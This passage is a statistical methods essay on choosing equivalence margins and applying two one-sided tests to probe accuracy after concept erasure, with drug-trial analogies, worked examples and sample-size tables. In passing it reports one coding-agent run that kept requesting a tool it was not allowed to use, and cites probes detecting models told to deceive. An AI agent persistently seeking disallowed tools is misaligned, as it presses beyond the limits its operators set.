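Another way to set a margin is to allow some fraction of the predictability that existed before erasure. He and colleagues report such a fraction, which they call retention: the amount by which an attack's AUROC exceeds 0.5 after erasure, divided by the same amount before. They tested LEACE on 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, measuring whether an attack could recover one attribute among people who shared the other. Retention ranged from 91.5% to 97.3% across four image models. That is clearly too high to count as erasure, but a researcher might be tempted to declare success at, say, 10%.

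Drug regulators have long used such fractions. When withholding an effective treatment would be unethical, a company can test a new drug against an established one instead of a placebo, but must show that the new drug is not too much worse. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) describes how to set the acceptable loss. The company first estimates the established drug's whole effect from past placebo trials, usually taking the cautious end of the 95% confidence interval. How much of that effect the new drug must preserve is then a clinical judgement. For example, past trials suggested that streptokinase, which dissolves blood clots, reduced deaths after a heart attack by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower confidence limit of 2.1. FDA wanted a new drug, reteplase, to keep at least half of the 2.1 points, so its trial had to rule out an increase in deaths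 of 1.05 points compared with streptokinase. It did, and FDA approved the drug.

In erasure, the fraction that remains is the harmful part. The calculation is otherwise similar, but it sets too loose a limit when the starting signal is large. If a probe predicts gender with 60% accuracy before erasure, it is 10 percentage points (pp) above chance, and a 10% rule allows 1 pp to remain. If it starts at 99%, the same rule allows 4.9 pp, or an accuracy of 54.9%. The concept that was easier to predict gets the looser limit, although an attacker's benefit depends on the accuracy that remains, not on how much the eraser removed.

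Regulators have noticed the same flaw. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns against justifying a margin clinically as a fraction of the established drug's effect without considering what losing that fraction would mean for patients. A large loss is not automatically acceptable just because the established drug has a large effect. The FDA notes that a large effect may call for preserving a larger fraction of it. It also reports that antibiotic trials, where effects tend to be large, commonly use a fixed limit of 10 to 15 percentage points, while trials of heart drugs usually preserve half the effect.

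The fraction of predictability that remains also depends on the scale used to measure it. If erasure lowers a probe's accuracy from 90% to 60%, and chance is 50%, a quarter of the accuracy above chance remains, but only about 5.5% of the information in bits. This result would fail a 10% limit on above-chance accuracy but pass a 10% limit on information.

The size of the original signal is still useful as a check on an absolute margin. The FDA does not allow a margin larger than the established drug's whole effect, because a drug that did nothing could then pass. Likewise, if a probe reaches only 51.5% on the unedited representation, that representation would already pass with a 2 pp margin. The researcher then has no evidence that the eraser worked, and the probe may also be too weak to find the concept.

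### Privacy, fairness and causal claims

How much leftover predictability is acceptable depends on the purpose. For privacy, the limits should apply to people rather than records, and to the most exposed people as well as the average. The FDA expects stricter margins when failure leads to an irreversible outcome such as death. Releasing data is also hard to reverse, because the hospital can't recall the representations once other sites have copied them. Attackers may also later find more records to combine with them.

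Fairness work is usually concerned with whether a decision will treat groups differently, and the accuracy of the best possible probe limits how large that difference can be. Suppose an employer's software shortlists people using only their erased representations. Its shortlist can serve as a gender probe that labels everyone on it a woman and everyone else a man, or the reverse. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues prove that the best attacker's advantage equals the largest difference between the two groups in the probability of any outcome, and that further processing cannot increase it. So if no probe can exceed 52% balanced accuracy, the software's shortlisting rates for women and men cannot differ by more than 4 percentage points. The margin should therefore be half the largest gap in rates that the employer would accept.

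For a competitive job, even a 4 pp gap may be too much. An employer that shortlists 5% of men and 1% of women stays within that gap, but men are five times as likely to be shortlisted. If the employer wants women's rate to be at least four-fifths of men's, and shortlists about 5% of men, the gap can be no more than 1 pp and the margin no more than 0.5 pp. This reasoning relies on the accuracy of the best possible probe, which may be more accurate than the one the researcher tested. It also fails if the software has other information that reveals gender when combined with the representation.

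Causal claims about what a model uses need a different calculation. Suppose a researcher erases gender from one layer of a model that predicts occupations, and the model still predicts "surgeon" for 10 pp more men than women. If no probe can exceed 52% accuracy on the erased layer, that layer can account for a gap of at most 4 pp. The rest must have reached the output by another route, perhaps through a part of the model the researcher did not edit. If the gap were only 3 pp, the leftover predictability could explain all of it. The margin should therefore be less than half the smallest difference in behaviour that the researcher wants to explain.

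Theory may justify a wider margin. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* describes a study of whether women's faces redden during the fertile phase of their cycle as a signal to men. Redness did increase, but too little for the naked eye to detect, so the hypothesis failed. Leftover information about the concept that only a specially trained probe can find may likewise make no difference to a model that never learned to use it. But the researcher would need evidence of this from the model's behaviour, not just the probe's accuracy.

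A causal claim also needs a limit on how much the edit damages everything else. Replacing every representation with zeros would pass any margin for gender, but the model's behaviour would then change for reasons unrelated to gender. *MANCE* compares erasers under a fixed limit on how much they may reduce accuracy on a control concept, which the edit is supposed to leave alone. The measure counts gains in control accuracy as zero damage, so they can't offset losses elsewhere. Some erasers stay within the limit in only a few settings, so the paper treats a low average leftover predictability across few settings as weaker evidence than the same average across all of them.

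### Is the number arbitrary?

Someone may still ask why the margin should be 2 pp rather than 1.5 or 3. Drug companies raised a similar objection to FDA's 2010 draft guidance. According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, they found the definition of the clinical margin vague and subjective, and the final version did not give a new one. In comments on the draft, EFSPI (2025), a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, proposes avoiding the choice by requiring a company to show only that its drug kept some part of the established drug's effect.

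The objection is right that no calculation can separate a margin of 1.9 pp from one of 2.1 pp. But the proposed alternative would not work for erasure, because it would mean accepting any eraser that removed some of the signal. Using the ordinary significance test doesn't avoid choosing a margin either. On 200 biographies, that test usually misses leftover predictability of 5 pp, so a researcher who relies on it tolerates that much without justifying it.

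Arguing from consequences also narrows the choice of margin more than the objection suggests. Anyone who accepts that an attacker may have 100 nearly independent posts by each person has to reject a margin of 2 pp per post, whatever they think of 1.5 on a single post. A critic can dispute the number of posts or the amount at stake and then recalculate. The researcher can help by showing how the margin changes under other reasonable assumptions. Reporting the confidence interval also lets readers who want a stricter margin apply their own.

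The researcher should still fix the main margin before seeing the results. EMA strongly discourages later changes, because it is hard to show convincingly that the data did not influence them. It also rejects choosing an arbitrary margin just so that a trial of feasible size can meet it. If the consequences call for a margin of 0.25 pp, the researcher should report when the test set is too small to support that claim, rather than widen the margin to 2 pp.

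## Margins taken from noise, controls, convention or the data

Many erasure studies have no particular attacker or decision to calculate a margin from. Someone comparing two erasers on public photographs, for instance, may not know who would use the leftover predictability. Researchers in this position still need a margin, and they usually take it from the noise in their measurements, another difference in the experiment, earlier papers, or the results themselves.

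### The noise level of the probe

He and colleagues set their margin by shuffling labels. After erasing an attribute, they shuffle its labels among the attacker's training records, keeping each label within its group for the permitted task (for the X-rays, among images with the same diagnosis). They then train the attack on the shuffled labels and score it on test records with their true labels. The attack has nothing real to learn, so its AUROC should be close to 0.5, and repeating the shuffle shows how far it strays by luck. The margin is

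δ = max(0.02, q − 0.5)

where q is the 97.5th percentile of the shuffled AUROCs.

For the celebrity photographs, ten attribute pairs, four image models and ten shuffles of each gave a margin of 0.0233. For the chest X-rays, where patients have private medical information to protect, 20 shuffles with one image model gave 0.0785, a limit more than three times as loose. If a probe's scores follow two bell curves of equal width and the classes are the same size, these margins correspond to accuracies of about 51.6% and 55.6%.

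The X-ray margin is large partly because some of the groups are small. Each test group has only 34 images that show a tube but no pneumothorax, so an uninformative score has a standard error of about 0.05 on that diagnosis. With 20 shuffles, the 97.5th percentile falls between the two highest results, so one or two unusually high results determine it. Because the test labels are real, a probe trained on shuffled labels can also pick up a real difference between the groups by chance. A representation that leaks more can therefore produce a wider spread and a larger margin.

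Whether a large margin is cautious or lenient depends on the claim. To show that LEACE leaves a leak, He and colleagues required an AUROC more than δ above 0.5, so a larger δ made their claim harder to support. They also tested whether their variant of LEACE leaks more than LEACE itself. The variant passed if its AUROC was less than δ above LEACE's, so a larger δ made passing easier. They acknowledge this and say that δ is a detection margin, "not a tolerance for additional leakage".

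The choice of margin didn't affect the result for the main image model. The variant's AUROC was 0.004 lower than LEACE's, with a 95% interval from −0.021 to 0.014, which would also have passed a margin of 0.02. With the two other image models, the variant's AUROC was 0.025 and 0.023 higher, and the intervals reached 0.046 and 0.038. Both intervals exclude zero, so the study detected these increases, yet both are well inside the "detection" margin of 0.0785. Neither would have passed the margin from the photographs. The detection margin is too wide for this comparison partly because the shuffles measure the noise in a single attack, whereas the test compares two erasers on the same patients, so much of the noise cancels out.

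The same problem arises with plain accuracy. If a probe guesses at random on n people, half of them women, the 97.5th percentile of its accuracy is about 98/√n percentage points above chance. Suppose a researcher uses that as the margin and passes the eraser if the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit for residual accuracy is below it. The table shows how often a perfect eraser would pass with this margin and with a fixed margin of 2 percentage points.

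| Held-out people | Noise margin | Perfect eraser passes with the noise margin | Perfect eraser passes with a 2 pp margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.9 pp | 62% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 3.1 pp | 62% | 35% |
| 4,000 | 1.5 pp | 62% | 81% |
| 10,000 | 1.0 pp | 62% | 99% |
| 40,000 | 0.5 pp | 62% | nearly always |

With a fixed margin, a researcher has to test enough people for a good eraser to pass. A noise margin removes this incentive because it widens in proportion to the measurement error. With 200 people, a pass means only that accuracy is probably below 56.9%. With a million people, the margin would shrink to 0.1 pp, and erasers would fail because of traces of the concept too small for anyone to use. He and colleagues' rule has a floor of 0.02, which keeps the margin from becoming too small, but it has no ceiling to keep the margin from becoming too large.

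Shuffling labels is still a useful check on the test. If the margin based on consequences is 2 pp and probes with shuffled labels regularly reach 7 pp, the test set is too small. The researcher can find this out before looking at any real results.

### Differences the researcher already accepts

A margin can also come from a control, a variation in the experiment that the researcher already treats as unimportant. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, trained probes to find the places in a text where a language model predicts the next word badly. Each probe's score is the rank correlation between its output and the model's loss, after adjusting for the model's confidence and the length of the representation vector. Carmichael also tested whether a small neural network recovers more information from the representations than a linear probe does. Across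 ten models, the scores of the two kinds of probe were equivalent within ±0.03.

That margin is twice 0.015, a figure based on the choice of layer. In every model tested, the three best layers to probe differed by less than that. The argument is that if the choice among these layers doesn't matter, a gap of similar size between two kinds of probe shouldn't matter either.

This is better than using the noise in the comparison itself, because the tolerance comes from a separate measurement in the same units. But the factor of two is a free choice, and the tolerance is already generous, since the widest of the six model ranges Carmichael lists is 0.009. A difference of 0.03 also matters more in some models than in others. It is about a tenth of the linear probe's score in GPT-2 (0.29) but nearly a third of its score in Pythia-1.4B (0.106).

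Carmichael also uses a "detection floor" of 0.15, because random, shuffled and undertrained probes tend to score near or below it. Pythia-1.4B scores below this floor, but its real probe beat all ten probes trained on shuffled labels, which averaged −0.002 with a standard deviation of 0.036. Carmichael concludes that the remaining signal is real. The floor is reasonable for separating models with a strong signal from those without one, but using it as an erasure margin would mean declaring a signal like this one gone despite evidence that it is there.

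The obvious way to apply this to erasure is to retrain the probe from several random starting points and double the range of the results. If the retrained probes differ by 1 pp, the margin is 2 pp, and if they differ by 3 pp, it is 6 pp. A less stable probe therefore gets a looser margin, which is also the problem with the noise margin. Controls are more useful for setting the baseline than the margin. Rupa and Andy's control probe reached 80% on texts the model had never memorised. That gave them a "chance" level for their experiment, but no way to tell how far above 80% a result could be and still be harmless.

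### Conventional margins

In *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016) treat two classifiers as practically equivalent if their accuracies differ by less than 1 percentage point. They reason that small gains in a test often disappear in use because the population has changed or the training sample had an unnoticed bias. They call 1 percentage point a sensible default but say no limits are uniquely correct, and they suggest that anyone unsure report results for several widths.

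Their reason is a good one for deciding whether to replace one classifier with another. If changes in the data can outweigh a 1 pp gain, picking the slightly worse classifier does little harm. The same reason doesn't apply to erasure, where the comparison is with chance and the gain helps an attacker. Changes in the data could also increase the accuracy above chance that remains after erasure. An attacker with 1,000 independent posts by each person could turn 51% accuracy per post into about 74% per person.

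Other margins in machine learning are far wider. *The Organization of Inference* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) compared AI coding agents that write a plan first with agents that start work immediately, using an equivalence margin of ±10 percentage points on the share of tasks solved. With a small token budget, the planning agents' share was 10.0 points lower, and the equivalence test gave p = 0.50. An estimate on the edge of the margin gives this p-value because, if the true difference were exactly 10 points, the estimate would be equally likely to fall on either side of it. The paper rightly concludes that planning may still substantially reduce the share of tasks solved.

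One way to check a conventional margin is to ask whether the same researchers would report a difference of that size as a finding. Zhang and colleagues do. They report that planning without sight of the task lowered scores by 8.3 points at the larger budget, though they caution that the significance of this result depends on the test used. For erasure, a margin of ±10 pp would allow a probe to reach 60% accuracy and a hiring program to shortlist women and men at rates 20 points apart.

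A conventional margin has the advantage that it wasn't invented to suit a study's results. But this offers little protection if the researcher can choose among conventions after seeing the results, and these two conventions differ by a factor of ten.

### The smallest margin the data would pass

Some researchers avoid choosing a margin by running the equivalence test backwards. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, asked language models whether their internal computation had been altered, sometimes after a real alteration and sometimes after a sham one. Over 11,216 pairs of trials, the answers separated real from sham with an AUROC of 0.5007. Instead of testing this against a preset margin, Ferrara reports the smallest margin at which the test would have succeeded:

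θ̂ − 0.5 + z·SE

Here θ̂ is the estimated AUROC, SE is its standard error, and z is 1.645 for a test at the 5% level. The result was below 0.0015. As printed, the formula works only for estimates of at least 0.5. Below that, it gives too small a margin, sometimes a negative one, so the general version needs |θ̂ − 0.5|. For the 106 correct answers out of 200 biographies, the smallest margin is 3 + 1.645 × 3.5, or about 8.8 percentage points.

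Ferrara's bound is several times smaller than expected for 11,216 pairs. Finely graded scores with no ties would give a standard error of about 0.004 and a bound of about 0.007. The reported bound is probably smaller because the models' answers hardly ever changed. One model gave the same yes-or-no answer in every usable trial, which makes its AUROC exactly 0.5, but its confidence in that answer separated real from sham alterations with an AUROC of 0.647. A probe that labels everyone a woman produces the same false precision, so a very small bound is a reason to check the distribution of the answers.

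The bound is a valid confidence limit. If researchers repeated a study many times, the bound would fall below the true size of the effect at most 5% of the time. But using it as the equivalence margin would be a mistake, because any data would pass. A probe that was 55% accurate on 4,000 people would pass at 6.3 pp, and one that was 90% accurate would pass at about 41 pp.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied whether newer versions of the language models that grade research proposals are stricter than the versions they replace. For each null result, they report the smallest margin that would pass an equivalence test. Because these margins come from the data, they call them exclusion bounds. They use each bound to rule out effects at least that large, but they do not declare smaller effects negligible. For example, giving both versions of a model the same facts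 about a proposal changed the gap between their scores by 0.060 standard deviations, and the bound rules out changes of 0.143 or more.

In a replication with 33 proposals, the estimate was −0.082 and the exclusion bound was 0.427. Zhang and Yang consider this inconclusive because 0.427 is larger than any difference they could defend as unimportant. Another contrast in the same table has an estimate of 0.214 and a 95% interval from 0.059 to 0.368. This effect is statistically significant because the interval excludes zero, yet it still has an exclusion bound of 0.344.

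For erasure, it is best to report the bound beside the verdict on a preset margin. A reader who thinks 2 pp is too lenient can then see whether the data also rule out 1.5 pp.

### What a linear eraser leaves on new people

Before committing to a margin, a researcher should check that an eraser working exactly as designed could meet it. LEACE equalises the class means in the sample it is fitted to, so some difference between them remains in data from new people. A rough calculation by He and colleagues gives how large that difference can be.

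After rescaling, the representations have a standard deviation of about 1 within each class in all d directions. LEACE estimates the difference between the class means from n records, of which a share p are positive, and removes the estimated direction. The error in this estimate has a variance of about 1/(np(1 − p)) in each direction. If the original difference was large compared with the error, the part of the true difference that survives is the part of the error at right angles to the removed direction. It is spread over the other d − 1 directions, so its squared length, L², is about (d − 1)/(np(1 − p)). A linear score that points along it separates the class means by L. If the scores follow bell curves, the score's AUROC is Φ(L/√2), which is the limit.

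The formula doesn't include the concept's original strength, so a concept that was easy to predict leaves about the same residue as one that was only moderately easy to predict.

If an attacker has to estimate the leftover direction from m labelled records with the same share of positives, the separation is multiplied by about √(m/(n + m)). The table assumes a balanced concept and d = 768, the dimension of every representation in their study.

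| Records used to fit the eraser | Highest linear AUROC | Highest linear accuracy | Accuracy if the attacker has a quarter as many records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,200 | 0.678 | 62.8% | 55.8% |
| 40,000 | 0.578 | 55.5% | 52.5% |
| 305,000 | 0.528 | 52.0% | 50.9% |

With 7,200 records, LEACE probably cannot meet a margin of 2 pp on new people, and even 40,000 may not be enough. Guaranteeing 2 pp takes about 305,000 records against an attacker who knows the best direction, and about 61,000 against an attacker with a quarter as many records as the eraser. Halving the margin quadruples the number of records needed.

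The results on photographs suggest that the formula gives the right order of magnitude. He and colleagues fitted each eraser on about 93,000 images. For that many images, the formula gives an AUROC of 0.551 if half of them have the attribute, and a higher value if the attribute is rarer. Linear attacks on new people averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the image model. The close match is partly luck, because images of the same celebrity resemble each other, which made the effective number of records lower than 93,000.

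The formula is much less useful for rare attributes. When positives are rare, np(1 − p) is roughly the number of positives, however many negatives there are. Among X-rays without pneumothorax, the eraser's training data included only about 100 images with a tube. The formula gives 0.98 for this case, but the logistic regression attack reached 0.651 on the variant that erases separately within each diagnosis. With so few positives, the original difference is no longer large compared with the error, so the approximation is inaccurate.

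If the margin is unreachable, the researcher can collect more records, use a representation with fewer dimensions, or change which records the eraser is fitted on. He and colleagues tried the last of these by fitting the same variant on the X-rays that the hospital would release, leaving out only the attacker's own data. The logistic regression attack fell from 0.651 to 0.502 among images without pneumothorax, and from 0.594 to 0.483 among images with it. So nearly all of the linear leak had come from fitting the eraser on other patients. A neural network still reached 0.655. A hospital that has labels for everyone in a release can avoid the linear leak, although its claim then covers only those patients.

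### Fixing the margin in advance

Whatever the margin is based on, the researcher should record it before scoring a real probe on the test set. Zhang and Yang did this in six stages. They saved cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints that change if anyone edits the file) of each stage's settings, prompts and analysis code before the models produced any scores for that stage. They later made 17 amendments and documented each one before seeing the results it affected.

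Researchers can also fix a rule for the margin first and calculate the number later. He and colleagues wrote their formula for δ into a frozen plan, then calculated the X-ray value before examining any outcome. This leaves little room for adjustment if the plan also fixes the number of shuffles. They disclose that they had already run exploratory analyses on the same X-rays, so the plan was not completely blind.

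For an erasure claim, a workable rule has five parts:

1. Write the margin as a single number, in the units of the main score, with the argument for it. If it comes from a formula, record every input and calculate it on data outside the test set.
2. Check from the number of dimensions, the class balance and the sizes of the samples whether a good eraser could pass. If not, change the design or make a weaker claim, and leave the margin alone.
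3. Say which results will count as success, as failure and as inconclusive.
4. Say what will happen if records go missing or part of the experiment breaks.
5. Report the exclusion bound along with the verdict.

For the biographies, the entry might read: "We will test the probe on 4,000 held-out people, half of them women, with one biography each. The margin is 2 percentage points, the residual accuracy at which a data broker who pays 4 cents per biography and bets $1 on each guess would break even. We will claim erasure only if the data rule out a residual accuracy of 2 points or more, and report a failure only if they rule out anything below 2 points. Otherwise, we will call the result inconclusive."

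The fourth part matters when something goes wrong. One of Zhang and colleagues' plans required valid results from all 1,200 runs, but one run produced none because its agent kept requesting a tool it was not allowed to use. Before looking at the effects, they decided to analyse the missing run both as a success and as a failure, and they downgraded that whole part of the study to supporting evidence.

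A researcher may still find a good reason to change the margin after seeing the results, such as a mistake in the estimate of how many posts an attacker could collect. The paper should then explain the change, report the conclusion under both margins, and describe only the test with the original margin as planned.

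## Running two one-sided tests on probe accuracy

The researcher from the biographies example has now recorded the plan, erased gender and trained a new probe. On the 4,000 held-out people, half of them women, the probe gets 2,036 right. That is 50.9%, which is 0.9 percentage points (pp) above chance and within the preset margin of 2 pp. The probe's true accuracy may still lie outside the margin. The usual way to check is the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST), which drug regulators adopted for generic medicines.

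### Hypotheses and decision rule

Let θ be the probe's true residual accuracy and δ the margin. TOST has two null hypotheses, one for each side of chance:

- Upper: θ ≥ δ (the probe beats chance by at least the margin)
- Lower: θ ≤ −δ (the probe falls short of chance by at least the margin)

The researcher tests each at the 5% level and declares equivalence only after rejecting both. With an observed accuracy of p̂ and a standard error of SE, the test statistics are

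z_upper = (p̂ − 0.5 − δ) / SE

z_lower = (p̂ − 0.5 + δ) / SE

The upper test rejects if z_upper is below −1.645, and the lower test rejects if z_lower is above 1.645, because 5% of a normal curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations from the mean in each direction. These are ordinary significance tests, except that they compare the score with 52% and 48% instead of 50%.

The same procedure works for any fixed reference value. Eurachem's *Two One-Sided t-Test*, a 2026 leaflet from a European network for measurement in chemistry, applies it to a method for checking that drug-making equipment is clean. The method should recover between 80% and 106.4% of the residue placed on a surface. Six trials averaged 98.2%, with a confidence interval from 96.2% to 100.1%, so the method passed. The limits are not equally far from 100% because recovering too much and recovering too little mean different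 things. For a balanced concept, the limits should be equally far from chance, since reversing the answers of a probe that scores below chance puts it the same distance above chance.

The leaflet treats full recovery as a reference with no uncertainty, and a 50% baseline also has none when exactly half the test set are women. But a baseline from a control probe has its own sampling error. If the researcher scores the two probes on separate test sets of the same size, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 41% larger than that of one score.

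### Why each test can use the full 5%

TOST doesn't need a stricter threshold for each test to offset the extra chance of a false alarm from running two. The researcher can claim equivalence only by rejecting both null hypotheses. Suppose the probe's true accuracy is 53%, so that a claim of equivalence would be false. The upper null hypothesis is then true, and a test at the 5% level rejects it at most 5% of the time. Having to reject the lower null hypothesis too can't make a false claim more likely. If the true accuracy is 47%, the lower test gives the same protection.

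Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's "Blood Simple" with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014) contrasts it with union-intersection tests, where the individual tests do have to be stricter. The ordinary two-sided test of 50% accuracy is a union-intersection test. A score far enough from chance in either direction is enough to reject, so each direction is tested at only the 2.5% level.

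TOST also has an interval form. Rearranging the two formulas shows that both tests reject exactly when

p̂ + 1.645 × SE < 0.5 + δ and p̂ − 1.645 × SE > 0.5 − δ

The left-hand sides are the ends of a 90% confidence interval, so the probe passes if the whole interval lies between 48% and 52%. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because it leaves out 5% at each end. The risk of a false claim is still 5%, because a true accuracy outside the margin can only be on one side of it.

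This match depends on how the interval is built. Berger and Hsu (1996) warn in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets* that 5% equivalence tests do not correspond to 90% intervals in general. An interval that leaves out 8% above and 2% below also has 90% coverage, but its upper end is too low, so a probe whose true accuracy is exactly 52% could pass up to 8% of the time.

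### Testing the 2,036 correct answers

The standard error is √(0.509 × 0.491 / 4,000), or 0.79 pp. The two tests give

z_upper = (0.9 − 2) / 0.79 = −1.39, p ≈ 0.08

z_lower = (0.9 + 2) / 0.79 = 3.67, p ≈ 0.0001

The lower test easily rules out an accuracy of 48% or less, but the upper test doesn't rule out 52% or more. Researchers normally report only the larger p-value, because if it is below 0.05, the smaller one must be too. Carmichael does this for the comparison of linear and neural-network probes. Here the larger p-value is 0.08, so the researcher cannot claim equivalence. The 90% interval runs from 49.6% to 52.2%, so its upper end is 0.2 percentage points outside the margin.

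The ordinary test against 50% is not significant either (p ≈ 0.25).

### The exact binomial version

The normal formulas are approximations, and their standard error can be calculated from either the accuracy under the null hypothesis or the observed accuracy. *The FREQ Procedure*, from the manual for the statistics program SAS, describes both methods. The choice hardly matters when accuracy is near 50%. In this example, the null accuracy of 52% and the observed accuracy of 50.9% both give a standard error of 0.79 pp.

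An exact test avoids the approximation by adding up binomial probabilities. For the upper test, the p-value is the probability of getting 2,036 or fewer right if the true accuracy is 52%, which is 0.084. For the lower test, it is the probability of getting 2,036 or more right if the true accuracy is 48%, which is again about 0.0001. In Python, the statsmodels function `binom_tost` takes the number of correct predictions, the number of people and the two limits (here 0.48 and 0.52), and returns the overall p-value and the p-value for each test.

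With 4,000 people, the exact test passes any count from 1,973 to 2,027. The probe in the example got nine too many right.

Because counts are whole numbers, the exact test can't run at exactly 5%. A probe with a true accuracy of 52% would get 2,027 or fewer predictions right 4.8% of the time, and 2,028 or fewer 5.2% of the time, so the cut-off has to be 2,027. The matching Clopper–Pearson confidence interval is conservative for the same reason. According to SAS, its coverage can be well above the stated level unless the sample is large.

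With thousands of people, the versions of the test nearly always agree. An exception is 2,028 correct predictions, where the normal test gives p = 0.0499 using one standard error formula and 0.0500 (just above the limit) using the other, while the exact test gives 0.052. The plan should therefore specify which version determines the result.

### The AUROC version

For AUROC, the researcher replaces p̂ with the observed AUROC and sets a margin on the AUROC scale. If the probe's scores for women and men follow bell curves of equal width, an accuracy of 52% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.528, so the matching margin is 0.028.

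The standard error needs a different formula, because AUROC compares every woman with every man and each person appears in many comparisons. A rank-based method first finds, for each woman, the share of men who score below her, and for each man, the share of women who score above him, counting ties as half. The standard error is then

√(s_w² / n_w + s_m² / n_m)

where s_w² and s_m² are the variances of these shares among women and men, and n_w and n_m are the numbers of women and men. For a probe at chance with no ties, the shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a variance of 1/12. With 2,000 women and 2,000 men, the standard error is therefore about 0.009.

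Bootstrapping gives a similar answer without the formula. The researcher draws 2,000 women and 2,000 men from the test set with replacement, recalculates the AUROC, and repeats this several thousand times. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the results form a 90% interval, which has to lie inside the margin. If some people have several records, the researcher should resample people instead of records.

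Both methods treat the trained probe as fixed, so they measure only the uncertainty from the choice of test people. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives an example of how much this can leave out. Probes that detected whether a language model had been told to deceive had AUROCs of 0.965, 0.849 and 0.897 in three runs with different numbers of examples. The bootstrap interval for the first run, 0.948 to 0.978, excludes the other two results. A pass therefore applies to the probe the researcher trained, and another probe trained on new data might do better.

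AUROC can make the test more powerful because it uses the full order of the scores, not just which side of a threshold they fall on. Under the bell-curve assumption, a probe at chance has an 85% probability of passing the AUROC test with 4,000 people, compared with 62% for accuracy. But the researcher has to choose the main metric in advance. Running both tests and claiming equivalence if either passes gives a leaky probe two chances to pass, which can raise the risk of a false claim above 5%.

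### The four possible outcomes

Suppose the researcher had tested four times as many people, 16,000, and the probe had got 8,144 right. The accuracy is again 50.9%, but the standard error halves to 0.40 pp. The ordinary test now gives p ≈ 0.02, so the probe does significantly better than chance. The upper equivalence test gives p ≈ 0.003, so the researcher can also rule out a residual accuracy of 2 pp or more, which was not possible with the smaller sample.

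The ordinary test and TOST have different null hypotheses, and all four combinations of results are possible. The table adds two more invented scores to show the remaining combinations.

| Correct answers | Accuracy | 90% interval | Ordinary test, p | TOST, p | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,010 of 4,000 | 50.25% | 48.9% to 51.6% | 0.75 | 0.013 | Any leftover is below the margin, and the test detected none |
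| 8,144 of 16,000 | 50.9% | 50.2% to 51.6% | 0.02 | 0.003 | Some gender information remains, but less than the margin |
| 2,036 of 4,000 | 50.9% | 49.6% to 52.2% | 0.25 | 0.08 | Inconclusive: there may be none, or more than the margin |
| 2,100 of 4,000 | 52.5% | 51.2% to 53.8% | 0.002 | 0.74 | Some gender information remains, possibly more than the margin |

Results that are both significant and equivalent also occur in practice. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles in English and Korean, compared language models' accuracy in the two languages using a margin of ±10 pp. On 900 matched pairs of puzzles, all 12 models that scored well enough to compare passed the equivalence test. Four of them also had statistically significant gaps of up to 4.8 pp between the languages. Whether gaps of that size count as negligible depends on the margin, and a 4.8 pp gap could never pass under the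 2 pp margin used for the biographies.

With 8,144 correct answers, the researcher would be wrong to write that the probe found no gender information, because the ordinary test shows that it did. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* advises against calling an effect "absent" even when the ordinary test is not significant, and recommends stating the margin whenever the result is summarised. The researcher might write: "The probe was 50.9% accurate (90% interval 50.2% to 51.6%). This is significantly above chance, but we can reject a difference from chance of 2 percentage points or more."

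The 2,100 correct answers show that gender is still detectable, but they don't show that the probe's true accuracy is more than 2 pp above chance, because the interval starts at 51.2%. The researcher's plan allows a verdict of failure only if the data rule out all residual accuracies up to that margin. This takes a minimum effect test, which reverses the direction of the upper test. With 4,000 people, a verdict of failure requires at least 2,133 correct answers. Scores from 2,028 to 2,132 are inconclusive under the plan, though the paper should still report that a probe with 2,100 correct answers beat chance.

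A probe whose true accuracy is exactly at the 52% margin will get an inconclusive verdict about 90% of the time, however many people the researcher tests, because it has at most a 5% chance each of passing and failing. More data helps only when the true accuracy is some distance from the margin.

### How many people to test

TOST requires a minimum sample size, because the 90% interval has to be narrow enough to fit inside the margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) recommends TOST for this reason when claiming that a compressed model is as accurate as the original.

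For planning, the researcher usually asks how often a probe at exactly chance would pass. To pass, its observed accuracy has to be within δ − 1.645 × SE of 50%. A normally distributed score falls within 1.282 standard errors of its true value 80% of the time, so for 80% power

δ = (1.645 + 1.282) × SE = 2.926 × SE

Near chance, SE is 0.5/√n, which gives

n ≈ 2.14 / δ²

with δ written as a fraction. The table lists the results, along with the number of people below which no score can pass.

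| Margin | No score can pass below | 80% power at chance | 90% power at chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pp | 270 | 860 | 1,080 |
| 2 pp | 1,690 | 5,350 | 6,760 |
| 1 pp | 6,760 | 21,400 | 27,100 |
| 0.5 pp | 27,100 | 85,600 | 108,000 |

With just over the minimum number of people, passing is possible but very unlikely. With 300 people and a 5 pp margin, the probe has to get exactly 150 right, which happens less than 5% of the time even if the representation contains nothing about gender. These numbers assume independent answers, so 5,350 posts by a few hundred people would not be enough for a 2 pp margin. Requiring several probes to pass at once would also take more people.

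The running example has 4,000 people, fewer than the 5,350 needed. The margin is 2/0.79 = 2.53 standard errors wide on each side, and subtracting 1.645 leaves 0.885. A score falls within 0.885 standard errors of its true value about 62% of the time, so a perfect eraser would fail the test about 38% of the time. The researcher could have calculated this before testing anyone. SAS calculates power exactly by finding the critical counts, here 1,973 and 2,027, and adding up the probability of landing between them, which also gives about 62%.

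A one-sided test that checks only the upper limit needs about 1.55/δ² people for 80% power, or 3,860 for a 2 pp margin. This is 28% fewer than TOST needs, which is a good reason to check on validation data whether the probe's predictions need reversing. In very small samples, though, a one-sided test can pass just because the probe scores well below 50% by chance. With 200 people and a 2 pp margin, a perfect eraser passes the one-sided test only when the probe scores below about 46%, and it can never pass TOST.

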